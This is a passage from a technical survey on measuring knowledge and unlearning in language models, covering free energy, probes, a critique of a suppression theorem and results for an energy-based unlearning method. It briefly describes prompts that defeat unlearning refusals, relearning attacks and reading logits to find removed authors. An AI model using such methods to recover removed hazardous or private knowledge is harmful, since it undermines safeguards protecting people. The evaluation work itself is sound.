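Philosophers usually require more of knowledge than ranking the right answer first. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions into conditions that could be tested on a language model. The first defines knowledge as a true belief that is consistent with everything that follows from it. The second adds a justification. The third treats knowledge as basic and not reducible to belief, which for a model would mean that the statement is in some internal store of known facts. The fourth requires the model to arrive at the belief because it aims at truth. The fifth is practical and requires the belief to lead to correct predictions on relevant matters, at least most of the time.

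Fierro and colleagues translate belief as high confidence in a statement relative to its alternatives. This is close to the ranking definition, but their definitions of knowledge add further conditions. They illustrate these with Llama-3-8B, which answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know that they are mammals on the first definition. It does know this on the practical definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right, and on the justification definition, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals.

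Researchers still disagree about which definition is right. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The definition based on aiming at truth had the most support among philosophers. 62 percent of them agreed with it, as did 57 percent of computer scientists. When asked whether current language models know anything, 54 percent of philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent saying yes.

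The condition about consequences is useful in unlearning however this dispute is settled. A model might rank the genres for Montenegro at random and still favor the statement that she sets her novels in the past. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately leave related facts out of their definition, so $K$ can be low for one fact even when the model has related knowledge from which a user could reconstruct it.

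*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) focuses on what a probe finds. It proposes four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means the representation is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs. Coherence means it is logically consistent and does not change when a sentence is rephrased. Uniformity means the same way of reading it works across subjects. Use means the model uses it to produce its output.

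Accuracy alone does not show that a probe tracks truth, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier probe that was more than 80 percent accurate on simple statements. When they added negated sentences, like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negations. Coherence alone is not enough either, since a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be about as consistent as one that tracks "this is true".

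By these standards, *Inside-Out* offers good evidence of accuracy but little evidence on the other standards. Its definition averages over phrasings, but the experiment used only one phrasing per question to limit the resources needed, and it included no negations or implied facts. One probe covered all four relations, which shows a limited kind of uniformity, but it was trained on those same four. Gekhman and colleagues did not test use, which would require an intervention such as altering the representation and checking whether the answers change. Later sections describe experiments of this kind.

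The philosophical standard and the purpose of unlearning also call for different treatment of information that the model does not use. In the 9 percent of questions where the probe preferred an answer that the model never gave, the model evidently did not use the information that the probe detected. Herrmann and Levinstein would have reason to deny that this information was a belief. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge still has reason to care about it, because retraining could lead the model to use it.

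## Theory: what energy and output probabilities can reveal

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a model's output probabilities don't reflect the logits' overall level. Energy is a score that includes this level. Yang and colleagues propose using energy to measure whether a model has knowledge about a question. Computing it requires only a single pass through the model, with no sampled answers or trained probe. Whether energy measures knowledge depends on what the overall level of the logits means.

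### From energy-based models to free energy

An energy-based model gives each pair of an input $x$ and a possible answer $y$ a number $E(x,y)$, the energy of the pair. Training makes this number low for pairs that belong together, and the model predicts the answer with the lowest energy. LeCun and colleagues described the general framework in 2006. A formula from physics, the Gibbs distribution, turns the energies into probabilities:

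$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities favor low energies, and it is 1 throughout what follows. The formula is then the same as softmax if the energy of token $v$ is minus its logit, $E(x,v) = -z_v$. The free energy comes from the denominator:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{u} e^{z_u}.$$

It belongs to the text so far, $x$, and has the same value whichever token comes next. Taking the logarithm of softmax gives

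$$\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x) = z_v + F(x).$$

From here on, "energy" means $F$ with this sign, so larger logits give lower energy. Many papers plot $-F$ instead, so a falling curve in their charts means rising energy. The largest logits dominate the sum, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit. It is at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size below that value, or 10.8 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

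Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used free energy to detect inputs unlike those in a classifier's training data. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across its categories, so it can give one category a high probability even when the input fits none of them. One of their image classifiers gave a top probability of 1.0 for a photograph like those in its training data, and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which fitted none of its ten categories. The energies of the two images, $-11.19$ and $-7.11$, were easier to tell apart.

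With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, a detector based on the top probability wrongly accepted an average of 51 percent of unfamiliar images across six collections, and one based on energy accepted 33 percent. Using energy raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it on two of the six collections.

Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is $-\log p(y \mid x) = E(x,y) - F(x)$ for the right answer $y$. Reducing this loss lowers the energy of the right answer and raises the energies of the wrong ones. They argue that training also lowers $F$ on familiar inputs, because the right answer contributes most to the sum inside $F$.

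### Does low energy mean that the model has an answer?

Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning to unlearning. They take low free energy as a sign that a model has encoded an answer and can produce it confidently, and high free energy as a sign that it has no such answer and generates words largely at random. Successful unlearning should then raise free energy on the forget set.

A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to test the argument.

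| Logits | Highest probability | Energy | Mean logit | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.98 | −5.02 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 | −11.39 | 10 | 0 |
| −3, −8, −8, −8 | 0.98 | 2.98 | −6.75 | 2.38 |

The second row has the lowest energy of the three, although it has no preference among the tokens and so should have the highest. The third row is the first with 8 subtracted from every logit, which raises the energy by 8 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every logit lowers the energy by $c$ but does not change the probabilities, because the factor $e^c$ cancels between the numerator and denominator of softmax. In principle, one could therefore give a model any energy on any question without changing its answers.

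The last two columns explain the energies exactly. Averaging the equation for $\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x)$ over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and writing $\bar z$ for the mean logit, gives

$$F(x) = -\bar z(x) - \log V - D(x), \qquad D(x) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \log \frac{1/V}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when the model gives every token the same probability. $D$ depends only on the output probabilities, so it is an external score in the previous section's terms. Since $\log V$ is fixed, the only information energy adds to those probabilities is one internal number, the mean logit.

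If the mean logit were the same for every question, the argument would be somewhat stronger. The uniform distribution would then have the highest possible energy, $-\log V$ minus a constant, and any preference among tokens would lower it. But a model can prefer some tokens without knowing the fact in question. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the next token in an answer about Carmen Montenegro should give the genre. If "Historical" has a logit of 20 and every other token has a logit of 0, its probability is close to 1 and the energy is $-20.0$. If five genres each have a logit of 20, each has a probability of about 0.2 and the energy is lower, $-21.6$. The mean logit is almost zero in both cases. The second set of logits puts nearly all the probability on genres but does not indicate which one is right.

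Energy also works poorly under the definition of knowledge by ranking. For answers of one token, $F$ is the same for every candidate. Every right answer therefore ties with every wrong one, and because ties count as failures, $K$ is zero for every fact and every model. Yang and colleagues score longer answers by averaging the highest energies among their tokens. The energy at each position depends only on the tokens before it, so this score can differ between candidates, but it does not depend on whether the last token is right.

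Confident errors also lower the energy. If unlearning moves the probability from the right answer to one arbitrary wrong token, which Yang and colleagues call "spurious certainty", the energy is low even though the model never learned the wrong answer from any text.

### What training does to the level of the logits

The shift would matter little if training kept the mean logit steady. The derivative of the ordinary loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to a logit is $\pi_\theta(v \mid x)$ for a wrong token $v$ and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - 1$ for the right one. These derivatives add up to zero, so a small training step that acted directly on the logits would leave their mean unchanged. A step of size $\eta$ would change the energy by about

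$$\Delta F \approx \eta\left(\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x)^2 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right).$$

Training lowers the energy if the probability of the right answer is greater than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With 0.9 on the right answer and 0.1 on a single wrong one, the sum is 0.82, so training lowers the energy, as Liu and colleagues argue. If instead the right answer has 0.05 and the wrong one 0.95, the sum is 0.905, and training at first raises the energy.

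Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so it would raise the energy while the model still favors the right answer and lower it once the model favors a wrong token. The formula therefore predicts that energy first rises and then falls during unlearning, as it does in the training runs in the next section. The later fall does not mean that the model has recovered the forgotten answer.

In reality, training changes weights that all texts share, and the mean logit can drift. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use the fact that the mean logit is a linear function of the hidden state. If $R$ is the final hidden state and $\bar w$ is the average row of the output matrix, which has one row for every token, then

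$$\bar z = \bar w \cdot R.$$

Unless $\bar w$ is zero, the mean logit can vary from one text to the next. Earlier research found that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves $\bar w$ away from zero. The loss does not correct this. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) makes the same point in terms of curvature, noting that the loss is flat when all logits shift by the same amount, so such shifts can appear during training without affecting it.

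Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, used this freedom to compress models. They subtracted the same vector $a$ from every row of the output matrix, which lowers every logit by $a \cdot R$. Before compression, this left the predictions of six models, including Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, unchanged up to rounding error. A simulation in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) with 1,000 random hidden states also found no difference beyond rounding. Because $a \cdot R$ differs between texts, such an edit can change which of two questions has the lower energy without changing any answer. Gemma 4 is an exception because it squeezes each logit into a fixed range before softmax, so a shift made before that step changes the probabilities.

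Some training methods control the level of the logits, but they don't make energy a better measure of knowledge. Several recent models, including OLMo and Chameleon, are trained with z-loss, an extra loss term that penalizes the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. That logarithm is $-F$, so z-loss pushes the energy towards zero on every text, whatever the model knows about it. Stollenwerk and colleagues propose instead to subtract $\bar w$ from every row of the output matrix during training. The mean logit is then exactly zero and energy equals $-\log V - D$, which one could compute from the probabilities alone.

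### The assumptions that the argument needs

To infer knowledge from low energy, researchers must assume that the mean logit is comparable between the cases they compare, whether those are two questions put to one model or one question put to a model before and after unlearning. They can easily check this by reporting the mean logit next to the energy. They must also assume that the low energy comes from the fact itself rather than from grammar, a general expectation about the next word or a confident error. This is harder to check, but a retain-only model would help because it shows how low the energy is on the same question when a model hasn't learned the fact.

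Training can give energy a fixed reference level. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) describes the common shift as an extra degree of freedom in a classifier and uses it to represent the probability of the input itself, so a shift can change that probability. Ordinary language-model training does nothing similar. A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying next-token probabilities, and every shift cancels in each of them.

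*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) fixes the energy level in a model that picks one option from a list. The model can also answer "no option fits", which always has zero energy, and its training data include lists without the right option. For one request with no suitable option, softmax over the three listed options gave each a probability of about 0.33, while the new model gave "no option fits" a probability of 1.00. Marín argues that without such a reference, a threshold on free energy works only because of "regularities that training happens to produce".

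Yang and colleagues train for energy directly with an unlearning method called Energy-based Unlearning Alignment. It penalizes energy below one level on the forget set and above another level on the retain set, and it continues ordinary training on the retain set. This guarantees some relation between energy and the forget set, but lowering every logit by the same amount on forget-set questions would satisfy the forget term without changing any answer. Their results on the model's answers indicate that training did more than this, which energy measurements could not have shown. Once a method has trained a model to have high energy on the forget set, high energy there is no longer independent evidence of forgetting.

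*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that probabilities discard information about a model's confidence that the logits retain. It reports that a score based on logits detects false answers better than one based on probabilities. This is mathematically possible, because the mean logit is a linear function of the hidden state, like the output of a linear probe, and may well correlate with correctness in a particular model. But such a correlation is an empirical finding about that model, and unlearning could break it.

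### Directions that the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, set out to prove that a hidden state can carry information that the output never shows. They write the logits as $WR + b$, where $W$ is the output matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. Let $v$ be a direction, that is, a vector of length 1. Moving the hidden state a distance $t$ along $v$ changes the logits by $t\,Wv$. If all entries of $Wv$ are equal, every logit moves by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. The sensitivity of the output layer to $v$ is

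$$\Delta(v) = \min_{\lambda} \max_i \left|(Wv)_i - \lambda\right|,$$

which is half the gap between the largest and the smallest entry of $Wv$. They call a direction $\varepsilon$-insensitive if $\Delta(v)$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

The energy along such a direction follows from its definition. If $\lambda$ is the value that gives the minimum, then

$$F(R + tv) = F(R) - t\lambda + e, \qquad |e| \le \varepsilon |t|.$$

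With logits of (5, 0, 0, 0), $t = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the logits become (11, 6, 6, 6) if every entry of $Wv$ is 2. The energy drops from $-5.02$ to $-11.02$, but the top probability stays at 0.98. If every entry of $Wv$ is 0, neither energy nor the probabilities change. For a perfectly insensitive direction, $\lambda = \bar w \cdot v$, so even if many directions leave the probabilities unchanged, energy depends on only one combination of them.

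The output layer should rarely be completely insensitive to a direction in the hidden state, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions. However, it can be nearly insensitive to some directions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the output layer of GPT-2 Small barely responds to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of its hidden states. They also found neurons that write to such directions in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

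These neurons still affect the output through the normalization step before the output layer, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size. A large component in an ignored direction makes this step shrink the other components more, which shrinks all the logits. If the logits (5, 0, 0, 0) shrink to (2.5, 0, 0, 0), the top probability falls from 0.98 to 0.80 and the energy rises from $-5.02$ to $-2.72$, while the order of the tokens stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by fixing neurons at their average activity, with and without letting the normalization respond. For the neurons that write to ignored directions, preventing the response removed much of the effect on the loss. Information stored in an ignored direction could therefore still affect how confident the model is.

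### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues puts amounts of information on this picture. Let $C$ be the context, meaning the question and the answer so far, $Z$ the next token that the model samples, and $S$ the concept that the right response expresses, such as an author's genre. They split the hidden state into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi.$$

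Here $r_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for contexts with concept $S$, $\zeta$ is the deviation of a particular hidden state from that average, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. Any hidden state can be split in this way. The theorem then assumes that $v$ is $\varepsilon$-insensitive, that $\zeta$ has a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both $C$ and $S$. It states that

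$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$I(S;R)$ is the mutual information between the concept and the hidden state, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. $N(\mu_S)$, the entropy power, measures how widely the values of $\mu_S$ spread and equals their variance if they are normally distributed. In that case, if the variance is three times $\tau^2$, the hidden state contains at least one bit about the concept. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the variance of $\mu_S$ is 1, the output contains at most 0.014 bits. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that a method can reduce the information in the output to zero by making the output layer insensitive, without changing the information in the hidden state.

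However, the assumptions contradict each other. A language model always computes the same hidden state from the same context, and only the choice of the next token is random. So $C$ determines $R$, and $C$ and $S$ together determine $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is also independent of $C$ and $S$, it must be constant, so it cannot have a normal distribution with positive variance.

Both bounds have their own problems. $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is the information that the next token gives about the concept to someone who already knows the context. Anyone who knows the context can work out the hidden state and all the probabilities, and only the random sampling of the token remains, so this quantity is zero for every model, even an original model that answers every question about Montenegro correctly. An upper limit on it therefore cannot be evidence of suppression.

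The lower bound on $I(S;R)$ is also zero. $S$ is computed from a text, and the possible texts are infinite in number but can be numbered one by one. $\mu_S$ therefore takes only countably many values, which makes its entropy power zero. Reisizadeh and colleagues justify $S$ by noting that researchers often represent meaning in continuous spaces, but a representation computed from texts still has at most one value per text.

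The paper's appendix does not resolve this. The proof calls $\zeta$ and $\xi$ each a "noise variable" without identifying any source of noise in the model. It then holds the context fixed, varies the concept and lets the logits change, which is impossible if the context determines the hidden state. Adding random noise to the hidden states would not fix the second bound, because the next token would still be independent of the concept given the context.

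### What survives

One step in the proof holds without any of these assumptions. If no logit changes by more than $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is at most $\delta^2/2$. Moving a distance $t$ along an $\varepsilon$-insensitive direction therefore produces a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2 t^2/2$, and moving along a perfectly insensitive direction leaves the distribution unchanged.

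A simple construction proves what the theorem was meant to prove. Suppose a model's output probabilities do not depend on the component of its last hidden state along some direction $v$. Just before the output layer, after normalization, we can replace that component with $+v$ for authors of historical fiction and $-v$ for everyone else. The probabilities stay the same, but a probe that reads the component can always tell the two groups apart. If $Wv = 0$, the logits do not change, so the energy stays the same too. Output probabilities and energy can therefore both miss information in the last hidden state. This proves only that suppression without erasure is possible, and experiments are needed to show whether a real unlearning method produces it.

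The upper bound can also be repaired by leaving out the condition on the context. If $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $S$ alone, the same proof gives

$$I(S;Z) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The variation in $\zeta$ and $\xi$ can now come from the variety of questions, so the model needs no internal noise. $I(S;Z)$ is also a sensible measure of what the output reveals, since it is high when answers match the concepts and zero when the two are unrelated. But the theorem still assumes that, apart from their average position along $v$, the hidden states have the same distribution for every concept. This is a strong assumption, because it nearly amounts to assuming that the model keeps the concept only where the output layer cannot read it. The theorem also applies only to the last hidden state. Reisizadeh and colleagues probe earlier layers too, in experiments that a later section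 covers, and the theorem does not describe how the layers in between process the information.

### Why mutual information cannot detect erasure

Even a correct lower bound on $I(S;R)$ would not show that a model had kept the knowledge. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They showed that if different sentences always lead to different hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about any property of the sentence as the sentence itself. This is because one could, in principle, recover the sentence from its hidden states.

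Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that GPT-type models meet this condition. With random initial weights, the probability that two different prompts lead to the same hidden state at the last token is zero, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Rounding the weights or activations coarsely could create exceptions.

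For TOFU, then, the hidden state identifies the question about Montenegro, which has only one right answer. $I(S;R)$ therefore equals $I(S;C)$ in the original model, in the unlearned model and in a retain-only model that never saw her biography. It would be just as high in a model with random weights. As Reisizadeh and colleagues say, this quantity can remain high after unlearning, but it would also remain high after perfect erasure.

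These models differ in how easily someone could extract the answer. A decoder for the model with random weights could recover the question but would need its own list of authors and genres to answer it. For the original model, a simple probe trained on other authors might be enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for this difference by introducing a version of mutual information that depends on how much data is available for learning to extract the property. Processing a text can increase this measure by making information about the text more accessible, but it can't increase ordinary mutual information.

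Pimentel and colleagues recommend always using the best-performing probe, because it gives the tightest lower bound on $I(S;R)$. That advice does not carry over to unlearning, because a powerful probe trained on the forgotten facts could learn the genres itself and predict them from any model's hidden states. To find residual knowledge, researchers have to show that a probe can extract the genre from the unlearned model with less data, or with a simpler computation, than it needs for the retain-only model.

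## Experiments on energy and other confidence scores

Yang and colleagues tested energy on TOFU, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They first recorded the energy on forget-set answers while existing methods unlearned them, then designed a method that trains the energy directly. They also tracked the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the model's most likely next token.

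### How energy moves during unlearning

With GradDiff, the energy on the forget set rises and then falls. MSP falls and then rises with many of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested. They describe this as a shift from too little unlearning to too much. The model first loses confidence in the right answer and later becomes confident in something else, which the loss function does not specify. The gradient formula in the previous section predicts the same pattern for a single token.

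In such a run, the model can have the same energy twice, once when it has barely begun to forget and again when it has settled on a different answer. Someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell from its energy which stage it reached.

Two newer variants of GradDiff end with higher energy. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's term in the forget loss by a power of the token's current probability, $\pi^{\beta}$. SatImp uses the weight $\pi^{\beta_1}(1-\pi)^{\beta_2}$, which is small for tokens with probability near 1 or near 0. In both methods, the weight approaches zero as the token's probability does, which probably keeps the model from going as far into the second phase. Yang and colleagues interpret the higher final energy as a sign of more thorough removal.

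Their own scores only partly support this. They measure "erasing quality" from 0 to 10, where higher means more forgetting, by combining four signs of remaining knowledge: the probability of a paraphrased answer, word overlap with the true answer, the truth ratio, and extraction strength, which is the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the rest. On the 5 percent split, the newer methods, WGA and SatImp, scored 8.1 and 8.0, slightly below GradDiff's 8.6. But they kept far more of the model's other knowledge, scoring 6.8 and 7.3 for retention against GradDiff's 2.0.

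Averages also hide large differences between questions. After unlearning with SatImp, energy was high on some forget-set questions but almost as low on others as on retained questions. Yang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well energy distinguished forget-set questions from retained ones after several existing unlearning methods, and concluded that none of the methods separated the two groups clearly. They infer that the model still partly knows the answers to the forget-set questions with low energy.

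To check, Yang and colleagues read the models' answers in such cases and found that many were invented or unstable. One question asks what the parents of Hina Ameen, another fictitious author, do for a living. The original model answered that her father is a real estate agent and her mother a doctor. After SimNPO, a smaller Llama model said the father was a doctor and the mother a locksmith. Yang and colleagues take these cases as confirmation that energy indicates underlying knowledge. But low energy on an invented answer fits at least as well with energy reflecting the model's confidence in what it is saying, whether or not the true professions are still in the weights.

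Measuring the energy of a retain-only model could help decide between these explanations, because that model would also have to invent professions for Ameen's parents. Yang and colleagues omit this comparison, saying that such a model is often unavailable in practice, but the comparison would have been easy to make on TOFU.

### What energy adds to the highest probability

Energy and MSP are closely related. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, the softmax formula gives

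$$F(x) = \log \text{MSP}(x) - z_{\max}(x).$$

Energy therefore combines MSP with the largest logit. Yang and colleagues report that after SatImp the distribution of MSP across questions closely matches that of energy, and they use MSP because it is easier to interpret. Energy would be the better measure only if the largest logit added information that MSP lacks. One could test this by checking whether, among questions with the same MSP, the model knows the answer more often when the largest logit is higher. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test or a version of their method that uses MSP.

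They recommend energy partly because it needs only one pass through the model, but the same pass also yields MSP. MSP also has the advantage of staying the same when a constant is added to every logit. In the earlier five-genre example, MSP ranks the two cases correctly, unlike energy. Neither score distinguishes a confident error from a confident correct answer. A later section compares 20 measures but leaves out energy, so it does not settle which of the two is better.

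### Training energy directly

Writing $F_i$ for the energy at the $i$-th token of an answer, the loss function that Yang and colleagues use for Energy-based Unlearning Alignment (EUA) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EUA}} = -\mathbb{E}_R[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_F\sum_i \max(m_F^i - F_i,\,0)^2 + \mathbb{E}_R\sum_j \max(F_j - m_R^j,\,0)^2\right).$$

The first term is ordinary training on the retain set. The other two are squared hinge losses. On the forget set, the penalty is zero when the energy is above the margin $m_F$ and grows with the square of the distance below it. On the retain set, the penalty applies when the energy is above the margin $m_R$. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss is bounded below, and the hinge terms stop affecting a token once its energy has crossed the margin.

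The margins come from the original model. For each position, the method sorts the original model's logits and splits the vocabulary into an upper and a lower half. The energy of the upper half alone gives $m_R$, and that of the lower half alone gives $m_F$. If $P_{\text{up}}$ and $P_{\text{low}}$ are the probabilities that the original model assigns to the two halves, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is its energy, then

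$$m_R = F_{\text{ref}} - \log P_{\text{up}}, \qquad m_F = F_{\text{ref}} - \log P_{\text{low}}.$$

The upper half usually has nearly all the probability, so $m_R$ is almost equal to the original energy, and the retain term discourages any rise. If the lower half's share is one in a billion, the energy on the forget set has to rise by about 20.7 to reach $m_F$. With the four logits (5, 0, 0, 0), the original energy is −5.02, $m_R$ is −5.01 and $m_F$ is −0.69.

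Yang and colleagues also tried setting the margins by hand, which lowered the overall score on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.67 to 7.94. They explain that energies have different averages, spreads and scales in different models. This is a good reason to take the margins from the model itself. It also means that a given energy, such as −15, doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of knowledge.

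After training, the system uses energy to decide when to refuse. It scores each answer by averaging its $k$ highest token energies, with $k=5$. The threshold is halfway between the average forget margin and the average retain margin, both computed over their top $k$ tokens. If an answer scores above the threshold, the system replaces it with a refusal that repeats the user's question and often mentions copyright or privacy.

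On the 5 percent split, the average score was −12.1 for forgotten questions and −29.2 for retained ones, with the threshold at −20.6. The lowest score for any forgotten question was −15.6 and the highest for any retained one was −23.9, so the two groups did not overlap at all. (These figures seem to come from a different rule than the stated one. An average of the $k$ highest energies must fall or stay level as $k$ grows, but the reported averages rise from −12.4 at $k=2$ to −12.1 at $k=5$. They would fit an average of the $k$ lowest energies, which come from the tokens where the model is most confident.)

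### Results of the method

The main results combine scores for erasing quality, retention and language quality by taking their root mean square. These are the scores of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the 10 percent split. "DPO" is the method that trains on refusals (IdkDPO in the first section).

| Method | Erasing | Retention | Language | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16 | 7.88 | 6.25 | 5.81 |
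| NPO | 6.95 | 5.32 | 4.37 | 5.65 |
| RMU | 7.77 | 7.23 | 0.29 | 6.13 |
| SatImp | 8.18 | 7.68 | 0.60 | 6.48 |
| WGA | 8.71 | 7.68 | 0.37 | 6.71 |
| DPO | 5.94 | 7.32 | 7.54 | 6.97 |
| EUA | 9.48 | 7.78 | 8.65 | 8.67 |

EUA has the best aggregate score by a wide margin, but most of its lead over WGA comes from the language score. If WGA had EUA's language score, its aggregate would be 8.36. The aggregate is also lenient, since the original model scores higher than NPO despite having forgotten almost nothing.

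The language score comes from GPT-4o, which grades each answer to a forget-set question on how fluent and relevant it is, whether it avoids making things up, and how far it is from the truth. Under the grading instructions, only refusals that refer to the question can get the highest relevance grades, and a relevant answer that does not refuse gets 2 or 3 out of 10. EUA's refusals fit this rule very well because they quote the question. A retain-only model that made up professions for Hina Ameen's parents would score badly, even though unlearning is supposed to match that model.

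The erasing score shows that training changed the network itself and not only the refusals. The probability of the paraphrased answers, which the refusal switch does not affect, fell from 0.99 to 0.003. The truth ratio, defined so that higher means more knowledge, fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Erasing quality keeps improving as this ratio approaches zero, but a retain-only model can only guess, so it should not give the true answer a much lower probability than other answers.

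EUA detected 100 percent of forget-set questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even when Yang and colleagues added prompts designed to defeat the refusals. A filter that refuses any question containing a forgotten author's name caught about 94 percent. Instructing the model to act as if it did not know the author worked for 72 percent of questions on the 10 percent split, but for only 49 percent when an added line canceled the instruction. Translating TOFU into French lowered EUA's erasing quality only from 9.48 to 9.41.

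The advantage is smaller on other benchmarks. On WMDP's biology questions, EUA lowered accuracy from 64.6 to 25.7 percent, about the same as SatImp (25.5) and RMU (25.6), all close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the cybersecurity questions, GradDiff lowered accuracy to 26.6 percent, slightly below EUA's 27.4. EUA kept a little more general knowledge than the other methods, scoring 52.6 percent on MMLU against SatImp's 51.5, but the original model scored 58.5. On the books in MUSE, EUA, SatImp and GradDiff all reduced both memorization scores to zero, and EUA preserved the most on the retain set.

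Yang and colleagues then retrained the models from the MUSE experiment on the forgotten books for one pass. The score for verbatim memorization returned to 13 after EUA, 28 after WGA and 32 after SatImp. EUA resisted relearning best, but the result is hard to interpret without a retain-only model for comparison, because any model trained on the books would learn them.

### A label for forgotten questions or a measure of knowledge

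The gap between −15.6 and −23.9 and the perfect detection rate directly support the claim that training can turn energy into a label for forgotten questions. The evidence that energy already measured knowledge before anyone trained it comes from the curves during unlearning, which follow MSP closely, and the sample answers, which are often confident inventions. Perfect detection after EUA is not evidence for this second claim, because EUA trains the energy directly.

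With a label of this kind, someone with access to the logits could also use the energy to find out which authors the developer had removed. MUSE's privacy criterion is meant to prevent this, but Yang and colleagues do not report that score. The refusals reveal the same information to ordinary users. The refusal switch operates outside the network, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Protection for the removed authors then depends on what training did to the network's answers and hidden states, which the energy score does not show.

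### Confident wrong answers

The wrong professions are an example of a general problem with confidence scores. Ma and colleagues describe a case without unlearning, in which a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They start from semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. If all the samples mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, which suggests a reliable answer. In some datasets, however, nearly half of these answers were wrong.

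An alternative to semantic entropy is to average the negative logits of the tokens in the sampled answers. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.72 to 0.76 on Chinese trivia questions and from 0.70 to 0.75 on English ones. For a larger Baidu model, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06. When the sampled answers were unanimous, semantic entropy could do no better than 0.5, while the logit score had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, so it could detect confident errors, but only weakly.

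This does not show that the level of the logits caused the improvement. Since $-z_v = -\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x) + F(x)$, the score of Ma and colleagues adds each token's negative log-probability to the energy. Token probabilities can differ between two questions even when all the sampled answers agree in meaning. They might account for the whole improvement, and the experiment can't rule this out because semantic entropy was its only baseline. For unlearning, an AUROC of about 0.6 would be too low to decide whether a particular invented answer about an author has replaced a fact or only hides it.

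### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare energies from two successive steps of an answer. Suppose the model has the text $x$ and adds the token $v$. Softmax divides $e^{z_v(x)}$ by a sum over the vocabulary. They treat the numerator as an unnormalized probability of the text with $v$ added, and the sum as an unnormalized probability of $x$ alone. The longer text $xv$ then has two values: the logit of $v$ at the step where the model selected it, and the logarithm of the sum at the next step. Spilled energy is the difference,

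$$\Delta(x,v) = -F(xv) - z_v(x).$$

(The paper's printed definition gives this difference and then its negative. The sign used here matches the paper's finding that correct answers have lower values.) As an invented example, suppose a model is asked for Italy's capital. If it answers "Rome" with a logit of 20, and the log-sum at the next step is 21, the spilled energy is 21 − 20 = 1. If someone forces the answer "Sydney", which has a logit of 12, and the next log-sum is 20, the spilled energy is 20 − 12 = 8.

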